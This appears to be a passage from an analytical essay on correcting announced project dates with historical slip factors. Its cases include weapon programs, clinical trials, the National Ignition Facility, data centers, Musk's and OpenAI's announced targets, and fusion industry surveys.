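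The RAND gradient also has weaknesses. The experts probably graded the programs after the results were known, so they may have remembered the troubled ones as more ambitious. How early someone makes an estimate can also matter as much as how new the technology is. Of the ten programs graded as large advances, four had cost factors between 0.8 and 1.2, and for three of those four the earliest available estimate dated from late in development. Without these three, the mean factor for large advances would rise from 5.0 to 6.7 on the first analyst's figures and from 3.4 to 4.4 on the second's.

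There is much less evidence about time. Marshall and Meckling say that dates were more accurate for less ambitious projects, but they did not break the ten slip factors down by technical advance. The factors do limit how large the difference could have been within that sample. If the more ambitious systems had always had the higher factors, the five most ambitious would have averaged 1.8 and the five least ambitious 1.3. The three most ambitious would have averaged 2.0 and the three least ambitious 1.2.

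The real gradient was almost certainly smaller, because other things also delay projects. The RAND figures give a correlation of about 0.47 between the grade of advance and the cost factor. If novelty delayed programs only through the same problems that raised their costs, and the correlation of 0.57 between cost and schedule also held for these programs, novelty's correlation with delay would be about 0.27. This estimate is only a rough guide, because it combines results from different samples.

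A slip factor of about 1.3 seems reasonable for a modest improvement, and up to 2.0 for an ambitious new system, if the project eventually finishes. Applying RAND's cost gradient to time would give ambitious projects factors of 3 to 5, more than any of the ten systems showed. But ambitious projects are probably cancelled more often, and the slip factors don't include cancelled projects. GAO's recent reports of delays in weapon programs that started with immature technology are consistent with this pattern but don't measure the gradient.

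### Clinical trials

Delays in randomized clinical trials show how well researchers can schedule work that requires no invention. These trials compare treatments by assigning patients to them at random. Before a trial begins, the researchers calculate how many patients they need for a reliable result and say how long recruiting them will take. They don't know what the result will be, but they use a familiar method and can complete the trial even if it finds no benefit.

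*What influences recruitment to randomised controlled trials?* (McDonald, Knight and colleagues, 2006) examined the applications and progress reports of 122 trials that two British public funders had supported between 1994 and 2002. Only 38 of the trials (31%) reached their original recruitment target, and 13 of those did so only after a time extension. The other 25, about 20% of all the trials, recruited as many patients as planned without extra time. Slightly more than half of the 122 trials received an extension of time, money or both.

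Many of the trials were behind from the beginning. Recruitment started late in 41% of them, and 63% recruited more slowly than expected in the first quarter of the period. The most common reason was that fewer patients were eligible than the researchers had assumed. Doctors often overestimate the number of suitable patients, a tendency known as Lasagna's law. Pilot phases did not obviously help, as 27% of trials with one met their targets, compared with 26% of those without.

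Sully, Julious and Nicholl (2013), in *A reinvestigation of recruitment to randomised, controlled, multicenter trials*, repeated the analysis for 73 trials from 2002 to 2008. The success rate had risen to 55%, but the improvement may be smaller than it looks because they also counted trials that met a revised target or stopped early after an interim analysis as successes. Trials with an extension reached their targets no more often than trials without one.

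The largest review, *Recruitment, consent and retention of participants in randomised controlled trials* (Jacques, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022), covers 388 trials in reports published between 1997 and 2020. It includes all 151 trials from a 2017 review by Walters and colleagues, which it also summarizes. *Opportunities and challenges of delivering digital clinical trials* covers 50 British mental health and neurological trials funded from 2010 to 2020.

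| Review | Trials | Reached target | Reached target without extra time | Had an extension | Abandoned trials counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald and colleagues | 122 | 31% (original) | About 20% | 53% | Yes |
| Sully and colleagues | 73 | 55% (original or revised) | About 29% | 45% | Yes, as failures |
| Walters and colleagues | 151 | 40% (original) | Not given | 32% | Yes, judging by the shared selection rules |
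| *Opportunities and challenges* | 50 | 40% (original) | 40% | Not given | Yes |
| Jacques and colleagues | 388 | 63% (final) | About 43% | At least 28% | Yes |

The 63% in the last row is higher partly because it uses the final target, which researchers had revised in 30% of those trials, usually downwards. Jacques and colleagues report that 40% of the trials that Walters and colleagues reviewed reached the original target, while *Does a video clip enhance recruitment into a parenting trial?* cites the same review as finding that 56% reached "their recruitment target". The 56% is higher presumably because it counts revised targets. Lowering the target number of patients has much the same effect as rebaselining a schedule.

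Some reviews leave out abandoned trials. Young, Raftery and colleagues (2013), in *Do NIHR health technology assessment randomised clinical trials perform as well as expected?*, identified 125 British trials published between 1999 and 2011 and excluded five that researchers had abandoned. Including those five could change an overall percentage by at most four points, so the omission matters less here than it does for weapons programs.

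None of these reviews gives a slip factor, but the recruitment figures imply a minimum for some trials. In McDonald and colleagues' sample, 45% of trials ended with less than 80% of the patients originally planned. At the same pace, each would have needed at least 25% more time than it took, including any extension, to reach the original number. This does not apply to a few trials that stopped early because the difference between treatments was already clear.

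When recruitment runs late, the whole trial overruns by a smaller proportion than recruitment does, because the follow-up of the last patients takes a fixed time. If a team plans 24 months of recruitment and 12 months of follow-up, and recruitment takes 36 months, the slip factor is 1.5 for recruitment but 1.33 for the two stages together.

Trials are also one of the few kinds of research whose duration a forecaster can estimate from past results rather than from the team's own plan. Jacques and colleagues found that the median trial recruited 0.95 patients per center per month. At that rate, a trial with their median of 17 centers and median target of 480 patients would need about 30 months to finish recruiting. The slowest quarter of trials recruited 0.42 patients or fewer per center per month, and at that rate the same trial would need at least 67 months. At the rate of the fastest quarter,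 it would need 11 months or less.

With a range this wide, forecasters need a narrower reference class, such as earlier trials of the same disease in similar hospitals. Few teams seem to make this kind of calculation. Jacques and colleagues cite a survey in which 62 of 69 statisticians in British and European trial networks did not use statistical models to predict recruitment.

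## Whether records of building projects apply to open-ended research

Researchers running a clinical trial don't know what the result will be, but they know how to get one. Governments and companies also announce dates for open-ended research, when nobody yet knows a design that works.

Many research plans include construction, and records of building projects can help estimate how late that part will run. For the open-ended research, multiplying the announced time by a slip factor gives a misleading answer, however large the factor.

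### What a slip factor assumes

A slip factor works for forecasting only if the project has a fixed deliverable, has a known way to make it, and eventually finishes. A railway meets these conditions fairly well. Passengers can tell whether it has opened, engineers have built railways before, and most railways that reach construction open.

Records of building projects may not apply to open-ended research. The deliverable can change, for example when a sponsor who promised a result later promises only to find out whether the result is possible. Without a known method, planners can't reliably list the tasks and add up their durations, so the planned duration is a guess about how long the search for a method will take. The search may also fail permanently, in which case it is left out of the average delays, as a cancelled weapon program is.

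Construction projects sometimes fail too, as the Superconducting Super Collider did, but usually because someone stops paying, and a more patient sponsor could have finished them. More time and money won't help a research approach that can't work. A forecast for open-ended research therefore needs a separate probability that the current approach will never work, though a different one may still succeed.

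### A model that includes failure

Suppose there is a 30% chance that an approach cannot work. If it can work, researchers have a 20% chance of succeeding in each year that they haven't yet succeeded. This yearly chance is the hazard rate. Both numbers are invented, but they are enough to calculate the chance of success by any date:

- Chance of success within n years = 0.7 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ)
- Chance that the approach is hopeless after n years without success = 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8ⁿ)

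| Years since the start | Chance of success by then | If no success yet, chance that the approach is hopeless | If no success yet, chance of success in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30% | 14% |
| 1 | 14% | 35% | 13% |
| 3 | 34% | 46% | 11% |
| 5 | 47% | 57% | 9% |
| 10 | 62% | 80% | 4% |
| 20 | 69% | 97% | 0.5% |

Of 100 such attempts, 30 are hopeless from the start. Of the 70 that could work, about 23 will still have no result after five years. That leaves about 53 attempts without a result, and 30 of them, or 57%, are hopeless.

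If the head of the laboratory announced success in three years, the chance of meeting that date would be 34%. Multiplying the three years by 1.5, roughly the average factor for a railway, would raise the chance to 44%. Doubling them would raise it to 52%, and multiplying by five to only 68%. No multiplier can raise it to 70%, so reference class forecasting cannot give this laboratory a date with a 20% risk of lateness, as it can for a railway planner.

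When a builder finishes another floor, there is one less to build. But in this model, researchers whose approach works can expect to wait another five years on average, no matter how long they have already tried, and each year of failure makes it more likely that the approach doesn't work at all.

If many laboratories announced that they would finish in three years and worked under these odds, 30% would never succeed, and a database of finished projects would leave them out. The successful ones would take five years on average, so their mean slip factor would be about 1.7, almost the same as for nuclear power plants. Someone who saw only that average could easily treat the research as a slow kind of construction.

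The results depend heavily on the two assumed numbers. With a 10% chance of hopelessness and a hazard rate of 10%, the chance of success within ten years is 59%, hardly different from 62%. But after five years without success, the chance that the approach is hopeless would be 16% instead of 57%. A sponsor deciding whether to continue would care about that difference, but couldn't tell from five years of failure which pair of numbers is right.

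The constant hazard rate is also an assumption. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes searches in which the next attempt becomes more likely to succeed even as the overall chance of success falls. Suppose a laboratory has ten equally promising designs, tests one a year, and has a 70% chance that one of them works. The first test has a 7% chance of success. After five failures, the chance that any remaining design works has fallen to 54%, but the chance that the next one works has risen to 11%. After ten failures, the laboratory knows that none of the designs works.

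A sponsor's willingness to keep paying is weak evidence that success is near. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2024) models a researcher who chooses among several projects, only one of which might succeed. If the search is worth starting, the best policy in the model is to continue until the innovation is found, which may never happen.

### The National Ignition Facility

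The National Ignition Facility (NIF), the laser fusion laboratory in California, is a good test of the two models because its builders finished years before its researchers got the result they wanted. Its 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small metal cylinder, which gives off X-rays. The X-rays blow off the outer surface of a peppercorn-sized capsule, driving the deuterium and tritium fuel inward until it fuses. In the campaign to achieve it, ignition meant getting at least as much energy from fusion as the laser delivers.

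The original dates come from GAO's *National Ignition Facility* (2000). The Department of Energy approved the facility in 1995 and planned to complete it in 2002, and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which runs it, expected ignition by 2003. The table counts both plans from 1995 and uses whole years except in the last row.

| Event | Plan counted from | Planned | Actual | Slip | Slip factor |
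|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility complete | 1995 | 2002 | 2009 | 7 years | 2.0 |
| Facility complete | 1997 (rebaseline) | 2004 | 2009 | 5 years | 1.7 |
| Facility complete | 2000 (new estimate) | 2008 | 2009 | 1 year | 1.1 |
| Ignition | 1995 | 2003 | 2022 | 19 years | 3.4 |
| Ignition | 2000 | 2010 | 2022 | 12 years | 2.2 |
| Ignition | March 2009 (facility complete) | September 2012 | December 2022 | 10.2 years | 3.9 |

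A factor of 2.0 is high for a building project but within the range for nuclear plants. The completion date slightly understates the delay. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2010), managers moved some tasks needed for the first ignition attempt out of the construction project, including concrete doors to protect staff from radiation.

Applying the facility's own slip factor to the research that followed would have doubled the 42 months between completion and the 2012 deadline, and so predicted ignition in March 2016. In May 2016, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for NIF, wrote that the question was whether the machine could reach ignition in its current form, "not when it will occur". AIP's *National Ignition Facility May Never Ignite, DOE Admits* (2016) also quotes the agency as saying it knew of no target design that would guarantee ignition. NIF reached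 ignition six and a half years later.

The table's factors for ignition could be calculated only once the researchers succeeded, and in 2016 there was still a real possibility that they never would. Even now, the factor ranges from 2.2 to 3.9 depending on the plan, so it would be hard to use for another laboratory.

The construction record was a poor guide because the obstacle to ignition was the behavior of the targets, not the construction. *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012) summarized the views of outside scientists who inspected the program in May 2012. They considered the laser, measuring instruments and operations outstanding, and one reviewer said that no other large facility had started up so well. But the targets didn't behave as the computer models had predicted. The campaign's main measure of progress was at 10% of the required level, and the reviewers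 thought ignition that year highly unlikely.

The schedule had depended on those models. Deeney, an official, told Physics Today in 2012 that the campaign's planners had assumed the computer codes would be a good guide to ignition, and had learned that they were not. Allowing extra time for construction problems could not correct this assumption, because it was about physics.

Independent scientists had seen the risk much earlier. In *NIF Ignition*, a review by the JASON group of government science advisers, Hammer, Bildsten and colleagues (2005) called success in the first attempts in 2010 possible but unlikely. They found it "extremely difficult" to predict how many experiments or how much time ignition would need, a judgment that was more informative than the official date. They listed laser light interacting with hot gas in the cylinder and uneven implosions among the main risks, and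 both became serious problems.

Treating the delay as proof of failure would have been just as wrong. Stephen Bodner, a former head of laser fusion at the US Naval Research Laboratory, predicted in 1995 that instabilities would prevent NIF from compressing its fuel evenly enough. In 2016 he said the agency's report vindicated him. On 5 December 2022, the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules to a target, and fusion released about 3.15 megajoules. The shot used roughly 300 megajoules of electricity, so NIF was still very far from being a power plant.

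The invented 30% and 20% would also have made a forecaster too pessimistic. Seven years after March 2009, the forecaster would have put the chance that the approach was hopeless at 67%, and after 13 years at 89%. The forecast chance of success in the year it came would have been only about 2%. Other numbers would have done better, but the main weakness was that the calculation used no evidence except the lack of success.

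The researchers were learning and changing the design during those years. From 2019 they used a smaller cylinder to heat the capsule more effectively, and they later shrank the openings where the laser enters. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Future of Ignition* (2025) credits these changes with producing a plasma in August 2021 that met the scientific conditions for ignition, although it released less energy than the laser delivered. For the December 2022 shot, the team used a capsule shell about 10% thicker and nearly 10% more laser energy, according to Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone* (2022).

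A forecaster who followed those experiments would have had good reason to raise the hazard rate in 2021. Earlier progress was harder to interpret because small improvements near the threshold can produce much larger gains in fusion energy, so progress can look slow until shortly before ignition. In *NIF Ignition*, the JASON reviewers had warned that this sensitivity also meant small unfavorable changes could prevent ignition.

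Once one design worked, improvement came much faster. The laboratory had achieved ignition eight times by late May 2025, and its best shot released 8.6 megajoules. AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026) attributes the higher yields mainly to better capsules and a more energetic laser. Such work is closer to ordinary development of a known design, so records of past projects are more useful here than they were in 2009.

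### An HIV vaccine and the human genome

NIF's researchers succeeded after a long delay, but an early forecast can be much further off, as the promise of an HIV vaccine shows. On 23 April 1984, US Health Secretary Margaret Heckler announced that scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS. *Background on AIDS Virus* (1984), a government paper released that day, stated that a vaccine "should be ready for clinical testing" within two years.

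Heckler promised only that vaccine trials would begin within two years, though people often remember it as a promise of a vaccine. The first American trial of a candidate vaccine opened in 1987, about a year late, which would be a fairly ordinary delay for a construction project with a two-year plan. There is still no useful vaccine. Forty years after the announcement, Apple (2024), in *The Cause of Aids*, judged Heckler's hopes for one "woefully wrong".

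Someone in 1984 who treated two years as the time to a working vaccine and multiplied it by five would have forecast 1994. By 2024, even a factor of 20 would have been too small. Four decades of failure show that the forecast needed to allow for the possibility that the methods then available would never succeed, although this doesn't prove that a vaccine is impossible.

Heckler later said that the virologist Robert Gallo had given her the two-year estimate and that nobody then knew how difficult the virus's replication would make the task. The quotation appears on a student history site, National History Day, so it is weak evidence of what Gallo told her. But the science journalist Judith Randal did question the optimism at the time, in MIT Technology Review.

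The Human Genome Project, by contrast, finished early. When it began in 1990, Congress heard that it would cost about $3 billion and finish by the end of 2005. It finished in April 2003 at a cost of $2.7 billion, according to NHGRI (2003), the US genome research institute. The slip factor was therefore a little over 0.8, although many scientists had doubted that it could meet its schedule.

The Human Genome Project finished early largely because it was closer to construction than its reputation suggests. Scientists already had methods for reading DNA in 1990, but needed to make those methods faster and cheaper and use them on a much larger scale. The work was repetitive, like building a solar farm, and each stretch of DNA they read brought them measurably closer to the end. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Human Genome Project Information Archive* records that progress was good enough for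 managers to revise their first five-year plan in 1993, two years before it was due to end.

Another reason the project finished early is that its managers did not promise the part that nobody knew how to do. NHGRI's *2003*, a page on the project's completion, defines a finished sequence as nearly continuous, with no more than one error in 10,000 bases. That definition allowed short gaps, and the project left out some regions that were difficult or impossible to read with the technology of the time. Researchers published an essentially complete human genome only in 2022. If that counted as completion, the slip factor would be about 2.1. The narrower goal was still sensible and useful.

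These famous cases were chosen because their results were extreme, so they can't show how often research fails. They do show that the word "research" is a poor basis for choosing a forecasting method. The people sequencing the genome had a working method and a countable amount of work left, while those seeking an HIV vaccine had neither.

### What does transfer

The best argument for applying building records to research is that researchers and their sponsors make the same mistakes as builders. The planning fallacy and selection occur whether or not the method is known. A vague plan may even make dates more optimistic, because nobody can point to a task the planner forgot.

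NIF's history supports this. GAO auditors who reviewed the project in 2000 found that its laser director had assured Congress and the Department of Energy that construction was on schedule while colleagues were briefing him on serious problems. Victor Reis, who helped create the government's program for maintaining nuclear weapons without testing them, told Physics Today that NIF was a lifeline for the laboratory, which people were talking about closing. The laboratory's interest in keeping its funding also gave it a reason to favor an early date for ignition.

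Past R&D projects also suggest that delays grow with technical ambition, so the difficulty of planning research is no reason to trust its announced dates more. Records of building and development are therefore a good reason to expect a research date to be too early, but they don't show by how much, or whether the result will come at all.

Research also often has to wait for construction, as at ITER. NIF's researchers could not attempt ignition until the laser was ready, so the seven-year construction delay accounts for more than a third of the 19-year ignition delay. People could have anticipated those seven years from a construction forecast made in 1995.

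### Frontier AI

Artificial intelligence similarly combines construction with research. Developers need data centers and electricity to train and run the most capable models. Like other large projects, data centers need builders, permits and grid connections. New capabilities depend partly on that equipment and partly on research methods, some of which may not exist yet.

Developers planned to open 110 data centers in 2025. About 26% were delayed and another 10% "quietly revised" their target dates, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026), which took the figures from the research firm Sightline Climate. In total, at least 36% had moved their dates. That is lower than the shares of late roads or dams, but the comparison is rough because some of the data centers may already have revised their dates before 2025.

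In February, Sightline forecast that 30% to 50% of data center projects planned for 2026 would be delayed. Latitude Media (2026) reported that developers planned 140 projects with at least 16 gigawatts of capacity, but that only 5 gigawatts were under construction. Axios reported in *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) that as much as 11 gigawatts showed no sign of construction and that a typical project takes 12 to 18 months to build. A typical project that had not started by late February would therefore not be finished in 2026.

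Analysts at SemiAnalysis argued that the forecast has little bearing on the main American construction pipeline. They wrote that most of the flagged capacity belongs to speculative projects, which inexperienced developers announced without financing or equipment and which careful analysts would never have expected in 2026. Their objection is convincing if the question is how much computing capacity the large AI companies will have. But someone judging the announced date in a developer's press release needs a different baseline, one that includes the speculative projects.

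Some of these projects may also never finish. Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*, reports that about a third of the data centers planned for the year are likely to be late or may never be built. That risk comes from money, permits and power, so a forecaster can estimate it from what happened to similar proposals. The published figures give shares of late projects but no slip factors, and the 2026 figures are forecasts made in February. They are a reason to add time to an announced opening date, but they can't be used to calculate how much.

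Recent forecasts of AI capabilities have erred in the opposite direction, predicting slower progress than occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Its median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from newer results that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. Multiplying the experts' timelines by a slip factor would have made this forecast worse.

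Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a later survey about the longest software tasks AI can complete with 80% success, measured by how long they take a human expert. The baseline was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2030, while superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028. The experts' two increases are each about 2.3-fold, but the first takes less than a year and the second three or four. The experts seem to expect a sharp slowdown, although medians from separate questions don't always form one consistent forecast.

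The experts' pessimism doesn't show that AI company leaders announce dates that are too late. The experts mostly predict other people's work, so the planning fallacy applies less to them than to the leaders. The two groups could err in opposite directions. A test score is also easier to forecast than a goal such as "human-level AI", whose meaning can change before anyone claims to have reached it.

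Where a goal has a measured trend, the trend is better evidence than a slip factor from construction. It already reflects the usual delays, because the companies that produced it were waiting for data centers and making research mistakes. Applying the slip factor as well would count some of those delays twice, unless delays become longer than before. The trend is much less useful if the goal requires an ability that the test behind the trend doesn't measure, or a method that nobody has found.

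### Choosing the record for each part of a plan

A forecaster should divide a research plan wherever the work changes from using a known method to looking for one, and use a different record for each part.

| Part of the plan | How to recognize it | What to forecast from |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Others have built something similar that works | Slip factors for the same type of project, from the same stage of approval |
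| Ambitious development | The main ideas work in prototypes, but nobody has combined them in a finished product | Slip factors for ambitious development projects, plus a separate chance of cancellation |
| Steady improvement | The same test has shown progress over several years | The measured trend, with wide margins |
| Open-ended research | Nobody can name a design that has produced the result | A chance of never succeeding by this route, and a hazard rate if it can succeed |

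Suppose a plan allows four years to build a laboratory and three years to get a result by an unproven method. If similar buildings take 1.5 times as long as planned, researchers will start after six years. Assume, as earlier, a 30% chance that the method can never work and, if it can, a 20% chance of success in each year of research that hasn't yet produced a result. The chance of a result by the end of year nine, after the planned three years of research, is then 34%. Multiplying the whole seven-year plan by 1.5 gives 10.5 years, but the chance of success by then is only 44%.

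The chance of never succeeding is the hardest number to estimate. Earlier attempts can help. Livermore's Shiva laser produced disappointing implosions in the late 1970s, which was a reason for caution about NIF three decades later. Where there is little history, the forecaster has to guess and should show how much the forecast depends on the guess. For example, the chance of a result in the three years after the laboratory opens is 44% if the chance of never succeeding is 10%, and 24% if it is 50%.

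## Correcting the dates that technology leaders announce

A slip factor can correct an announced date only if the date comes from a plan. Executives also announce years they consider likely or just hope for, and journalists often report all three kinds of date the same way.

### Kinds of announced date

| Kind of date | What the speaker is claiming | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | We will deliver by then | As a baseline |
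| Internal target | Our teams are working to this date | As a baseline, probably an ambitious one |
| Median forecast | It is as likely to happen before this date as after | Check how the forecaster's earlier medians turned out |
| Hope | It could happen by then | Forecast from other evidence |

A contract is the clearest kind of commitment. Helion Energy, an American fusion company, has a contract to supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028, according to the Fusion Industry Association's *2025 Global Fusion Industry Report* (2025).

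Managers sometimes deliberately set early internal targets. GameStar's *Elon Musk hat als CEO über 600 Versprechen abgegeben* (2026) relays a New York Times analysis suggesting that Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, uses aggressive schedules to make his teams work as fast as possible. Such a target can help a company even if it is rarely met, but outsiders who plan around it will usually be disappointed.

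Multiplying a good median forecast by a slip factor would make it less accurate, because the forecaster has already allowed for delays. A date that someone only hopes to meet is harder to use, because it comes with no plan. In 2011, for example, Musk said that SpaceX could reach Mars in about ten years, or "worst case 15 to 20 years".

People can also describe the same date as a goal, a prediction or a possibility. In a livestream in October 2025, OpenAI announced that it wanted an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive, calling the 2028 date "our goal". The Information described the two dates as a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026),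 Altman introduced the 2026 date by saying "we think it is plausible", which is a weaker claim than saying it is likely. The fairest reading is that March 2028 is an internal target, because Altman called it a goal and OpenAI still reports its progress towards it.

### Crowdfunded products

Few researchers have measured how late publicly announced products are. One of the better records comes from Kickstarter, a website where people pay in advance for products that don't exist yet. *Dynamics of Crowdfunding* (Mollick, 2014) covers the 471 funded design and technology projects whose founders had promised delivery before July 2012. In that month, two assistants looked up each project and found a clear outcome for 381.

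Only 24.9% of the projects had delivered on time, and 33% had not delivered at all. The 247 that had delivered goods were 1.28 months late on average. If the percentages refer to all 381 projects, about 95 delivered on time and 152 delivered late, so the late ones were about two months late on average.

The true average delay was certainly longer, because the study's average leaves out projects that had not yet delivered, and a product promised for June 2012 could be recorded as at most about a month late. Mollick doesn't report the planned durations, so the study gives no slip factor.

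Most of the undelivered third probably arrived eventually. For *Delivery Rates on Kickstarter*, Mollick later surveyed 47,188 backers and estimated that about 9% of funded projects never deliver, with a possible range of 5% to 14%. The samples differ, but counting undelivered products soon after the deadline clearly overstates how many will never arrive.

Larger projects were later, and so were projects that raised far more than they had asked for. A project that raised ten times its goal was half as likely to deliver at any given time as one that just reached its goal. Founders of the best-funded projects told CNNMoney that they had run into manufacturing problems, complicated shipping, certification and changes in scale. A technology company whose product attracts more money and customers than it planned for could have similar trouble.

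These projects were tiny, with average pledges of around $12,000, and many founders were amateurs. Their dates are still useful evidence. Kickstarter required a manufacturing plan and a clear delivery date in these two categories, so the dates are more like a baseline than a year mentioned in an interview is.

### Elon Musk's dates

Musk has announced so many dates that several people have tried to count them. The New York Times reviewed more than 69,000 of his posts and public comments from 15 years, using AI to help sort them, and found 602 business goals with deadlines. NDTV reports that, of the goals in the Times review, 19% were met on time, 35% were late or never met, 33% were impossible to verify and 13% were not yet due.

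The 19% figure understates Musk's record, because it counts goals that nobody can judge yet as if he had missed them. Among the goals with a known result, about 35% were on time. But a third of the goals were too vague to check or had no public update, and Musk may well have missed many of those.

His success rate has also fallen. NDTV reports that he met nearly three quarters of the goals he announced in 2015 but fewer than half of those he announced in 2020. According to FlowingData (2026), the number of goals achieved each year has changed little in the past five years, while the number of announcements has grown. The rate may have fallen because he promises more, rather than because his companies deliver less.

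The Times tally is hard to use for estimating how late a project will be because it counts statements rather than projects. The Daily Beast reports that Musk mentioned Mars targets 19 times. If the Times counted each mention, one late program lowered his score repeatedly. The published results also combine goals met late with goals never met, so they don't show how long the delays were.

Calculating a slip factor requires the date of the announcement. Hudson Labs (2026), which sells financial research software, lists 151 of Musk's predictions about Tesla since 2019 with announcement dates, deadlines and outcomes. The factors below are based on that list, with time measured in days. Where Musk named only a year, the deadline is the last day of that year.

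| Event | Announced | Promised by | Happened | Slip factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of Model Y production | October 2019 | Summer 2020 | January 2020 | 0.3 |
| Choice of a European factory site | July 2019 | End of 2019 | November 2019 | 0.7 |
| Opening of that factory | July 2019 | End of 2021 | March 2022 | 1.1 |
| Model S Plaid deliveries | January 2020 | End of 2020 | June 2021 | 1.5 |
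| Driver-assistance subscription | April 2020 | End of 2020 | July 2021 | 1.8 |
| Cybertruck | November 2019 | End of 2021 | November 2023 | 1.9 |
| Paid robotaxi rides in some market | April 2020 | End of 2021 | June 2025 | 3.1 |
| Tesla insurance | April 2019 | May 2019 | August 2019 | 4.2 |

These eight examples are not a random sample, and Hudson Labs does not explain how it chose its 151 predictions, but the pattern is still informative. Musk's dates for factories and new versions of existing cars were fairly good. His dates for driverless cars were much worse, and some of those goals have no factor because they have not been met. In 2019 he expected drivers to be able to sleep through a whole trip by the end of 2020, but Tesla still requires them to pay attention.

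The highest factor, 4.2 for insurance, came from a delay of only three months on a one-month promise. For very short promises, the delay in months is more useful than the factor.

SpaceX seems to run later than Tesla. New Space Economy (2026), a blog whose analysis has had no outside review, compared SpaceX milestones with the first date announced for each. The median factor was 2.4 for ten achieved milestones and 3.1 for new rockets and spacecraft. One of the ten doesn't belong there, because it compares the 122 days Musk's AI company took to build a data center with an industry norm of 24 months, not with an announced date. Removing it leaves the median at about 2.4.

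The blog also found that Musk's personal predictions for flight hardware had a median factor of 2.74, almost the same as the 2.80 for official company or NASA dates. This suggests that difficult hardware explains the delays better than Musk's optimism does, although eight milestones are too few to be sure. However, all five of the abandoned or overdue targets were Musk's dates for Mars.

### Fusion companies' forecasts

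The Fusion Industry Association, a trade body, asks private fusion companies each year when fusion will supply electricity to the grid. The surveys show whether the expected date moves as it gets closer, but they can't show how late the companies will be, because none of the main dates has arrived.

| Survey | Companies surveyed | Expecting grid power by 2035 | Expecting it by the end of the 2030s |
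|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 23 | – | More than two thirds said the 2030s |
| 2024 | 45 | 70% | 89% |
| 2025 | 53 | 53% | 84% |
| 2026 | 56 | – | 71%, in answers reported as "by the 2030s" |

The Fusion Industry Association (2024) wrote, "We have not seen timelines slip." A year later, the share of fusion companies expecting power by 2035 had fallen by 17 percentage points, according to World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report*.

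Some of the fall could come from new companies with later dates. But if every company answered the question, about 31 expected power by 2035 in the 2024 survey and about 28 in the 2025 survey, even though the sample had grown by eight. In that case, at least a few companies must have moved their dates past 2035 or left the survey.

The 2026 figure is harder to interpret because "by the 2030s" could mean before 2030 or before 2040, though most respondents surely meant before 2040. Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) says about 70% "still" expect commercial electricity by then, which hides the likely decline from 84%. The sample also changed again, as six companies joined and three withdrew, according to the Nuclear Industry Association (2026).

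The American Nuclear Society notes that companies take part voluntarily and don't have to be members of the association. Those that have closed or lost confidence are presumably less likely to answer, so the surveys would look more optimistic than the industry as a whole. The published descriptions also differ on whether companies were forecasting their own first plant or anyone's, and a company could reasonably expect somebody to succeed by 2035 without expecting to do so itself.

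### The correction

For a commitment or an internal target, the corrected date is:

- Corrected date = announcement date + slip factor × (announced date − announcement date)

OpenAI announced its March 2028 target on 28 October 2025, 29 months ahead. The table multiplies this interval by three factors from earlier records: 1.3 for American weapon programs in 2020, 1.65 for nuclear power plants, and 2.8 for ITER's original 2006 schedule. It also shows the results if the interval starts in September 2026, when OpenAI repeated the target.

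| Slip factor | Corrected date, counting from October 2025 | Corrected date, counting from September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | December 2028 | August 2028 |
| 1.65 | October 2029 | March 2029 |
| 2.8 | July 2032 | November 2030 |

None of these records is a good reference class for AI research. Weapon programs are probably the closest, because they develop new technology. The 2.8 figure comes from one extreme project that still isn't finished. The three dates span more than three and a half years, and they mainly show how strongly the result depends on the chosen record.

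The correction should count from October 2025. The slip factors compare finished work with an early plan, so they don't apply to a later restatement. If the count restarted each time OpenAI repeated its target, the correction would shrink towards zero without any evidence of progress. For example, if OpenAI repeated the target in February 2028, one month before the deadline, even ITER's factor would give a delay of less than two months.

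Musk's dates for a Tesla battery event show how misleading a revised date can be. In April 2019 he expected Tesla to hold the event by early 2020. In July he said February or March 2020, and in January 2020 he said April. Tesla held it in September 2020. Measured from each announcement, the actual wait was 1.5, 1.7 and 2.6 times the predicted wait, so the last forecast was proportionally the worst.

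Progress since the first announcement should still change the forecast. If OpenAI had shown by September 2026 that most of the necessary research was done, a forecaster could set the first plan aside and estimate the remaining work directly. The second column of corrected dates is based only on the passage of 11 months, not on evidence about the work.

October 2025 may be too late a starting point, because OpenAI presumably discussed the target internally before announcing it. Outsiders don't know for how long. At a factor of 1.65, each extra month of planning would make the corrected date 0.65 months later (the factor minus one), or about 20 days.

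### From one date to a distribution

A single corrected date looks more certain than it is. One way to show the uncertainty is to give the slip factor a lognormal distribution, like the one reported for software schedules. Suppose that the median factor is 1.4 and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 0.4. These numbers are illustrative, but they give a 20% chance of being on time, about the same as for large dams. For OpenAI's target they imply the following:

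| Chance of finishing by then | Slip factor | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.84 | October 2027 |
| 20% | 1.00 | March 2028 |
| 50% | 1.40 | March 2029 |
| 75% | 1.83 | March 2030 |
| 90% | 2.34 | June 2031 |

Someone who needs to be prepared when the system arrives should use the early dates at the top of the table, and someone whose business depends on having it should use the late dates at the bottom. A government writing safety rules would be unwise to wait until the median date, March 2029.

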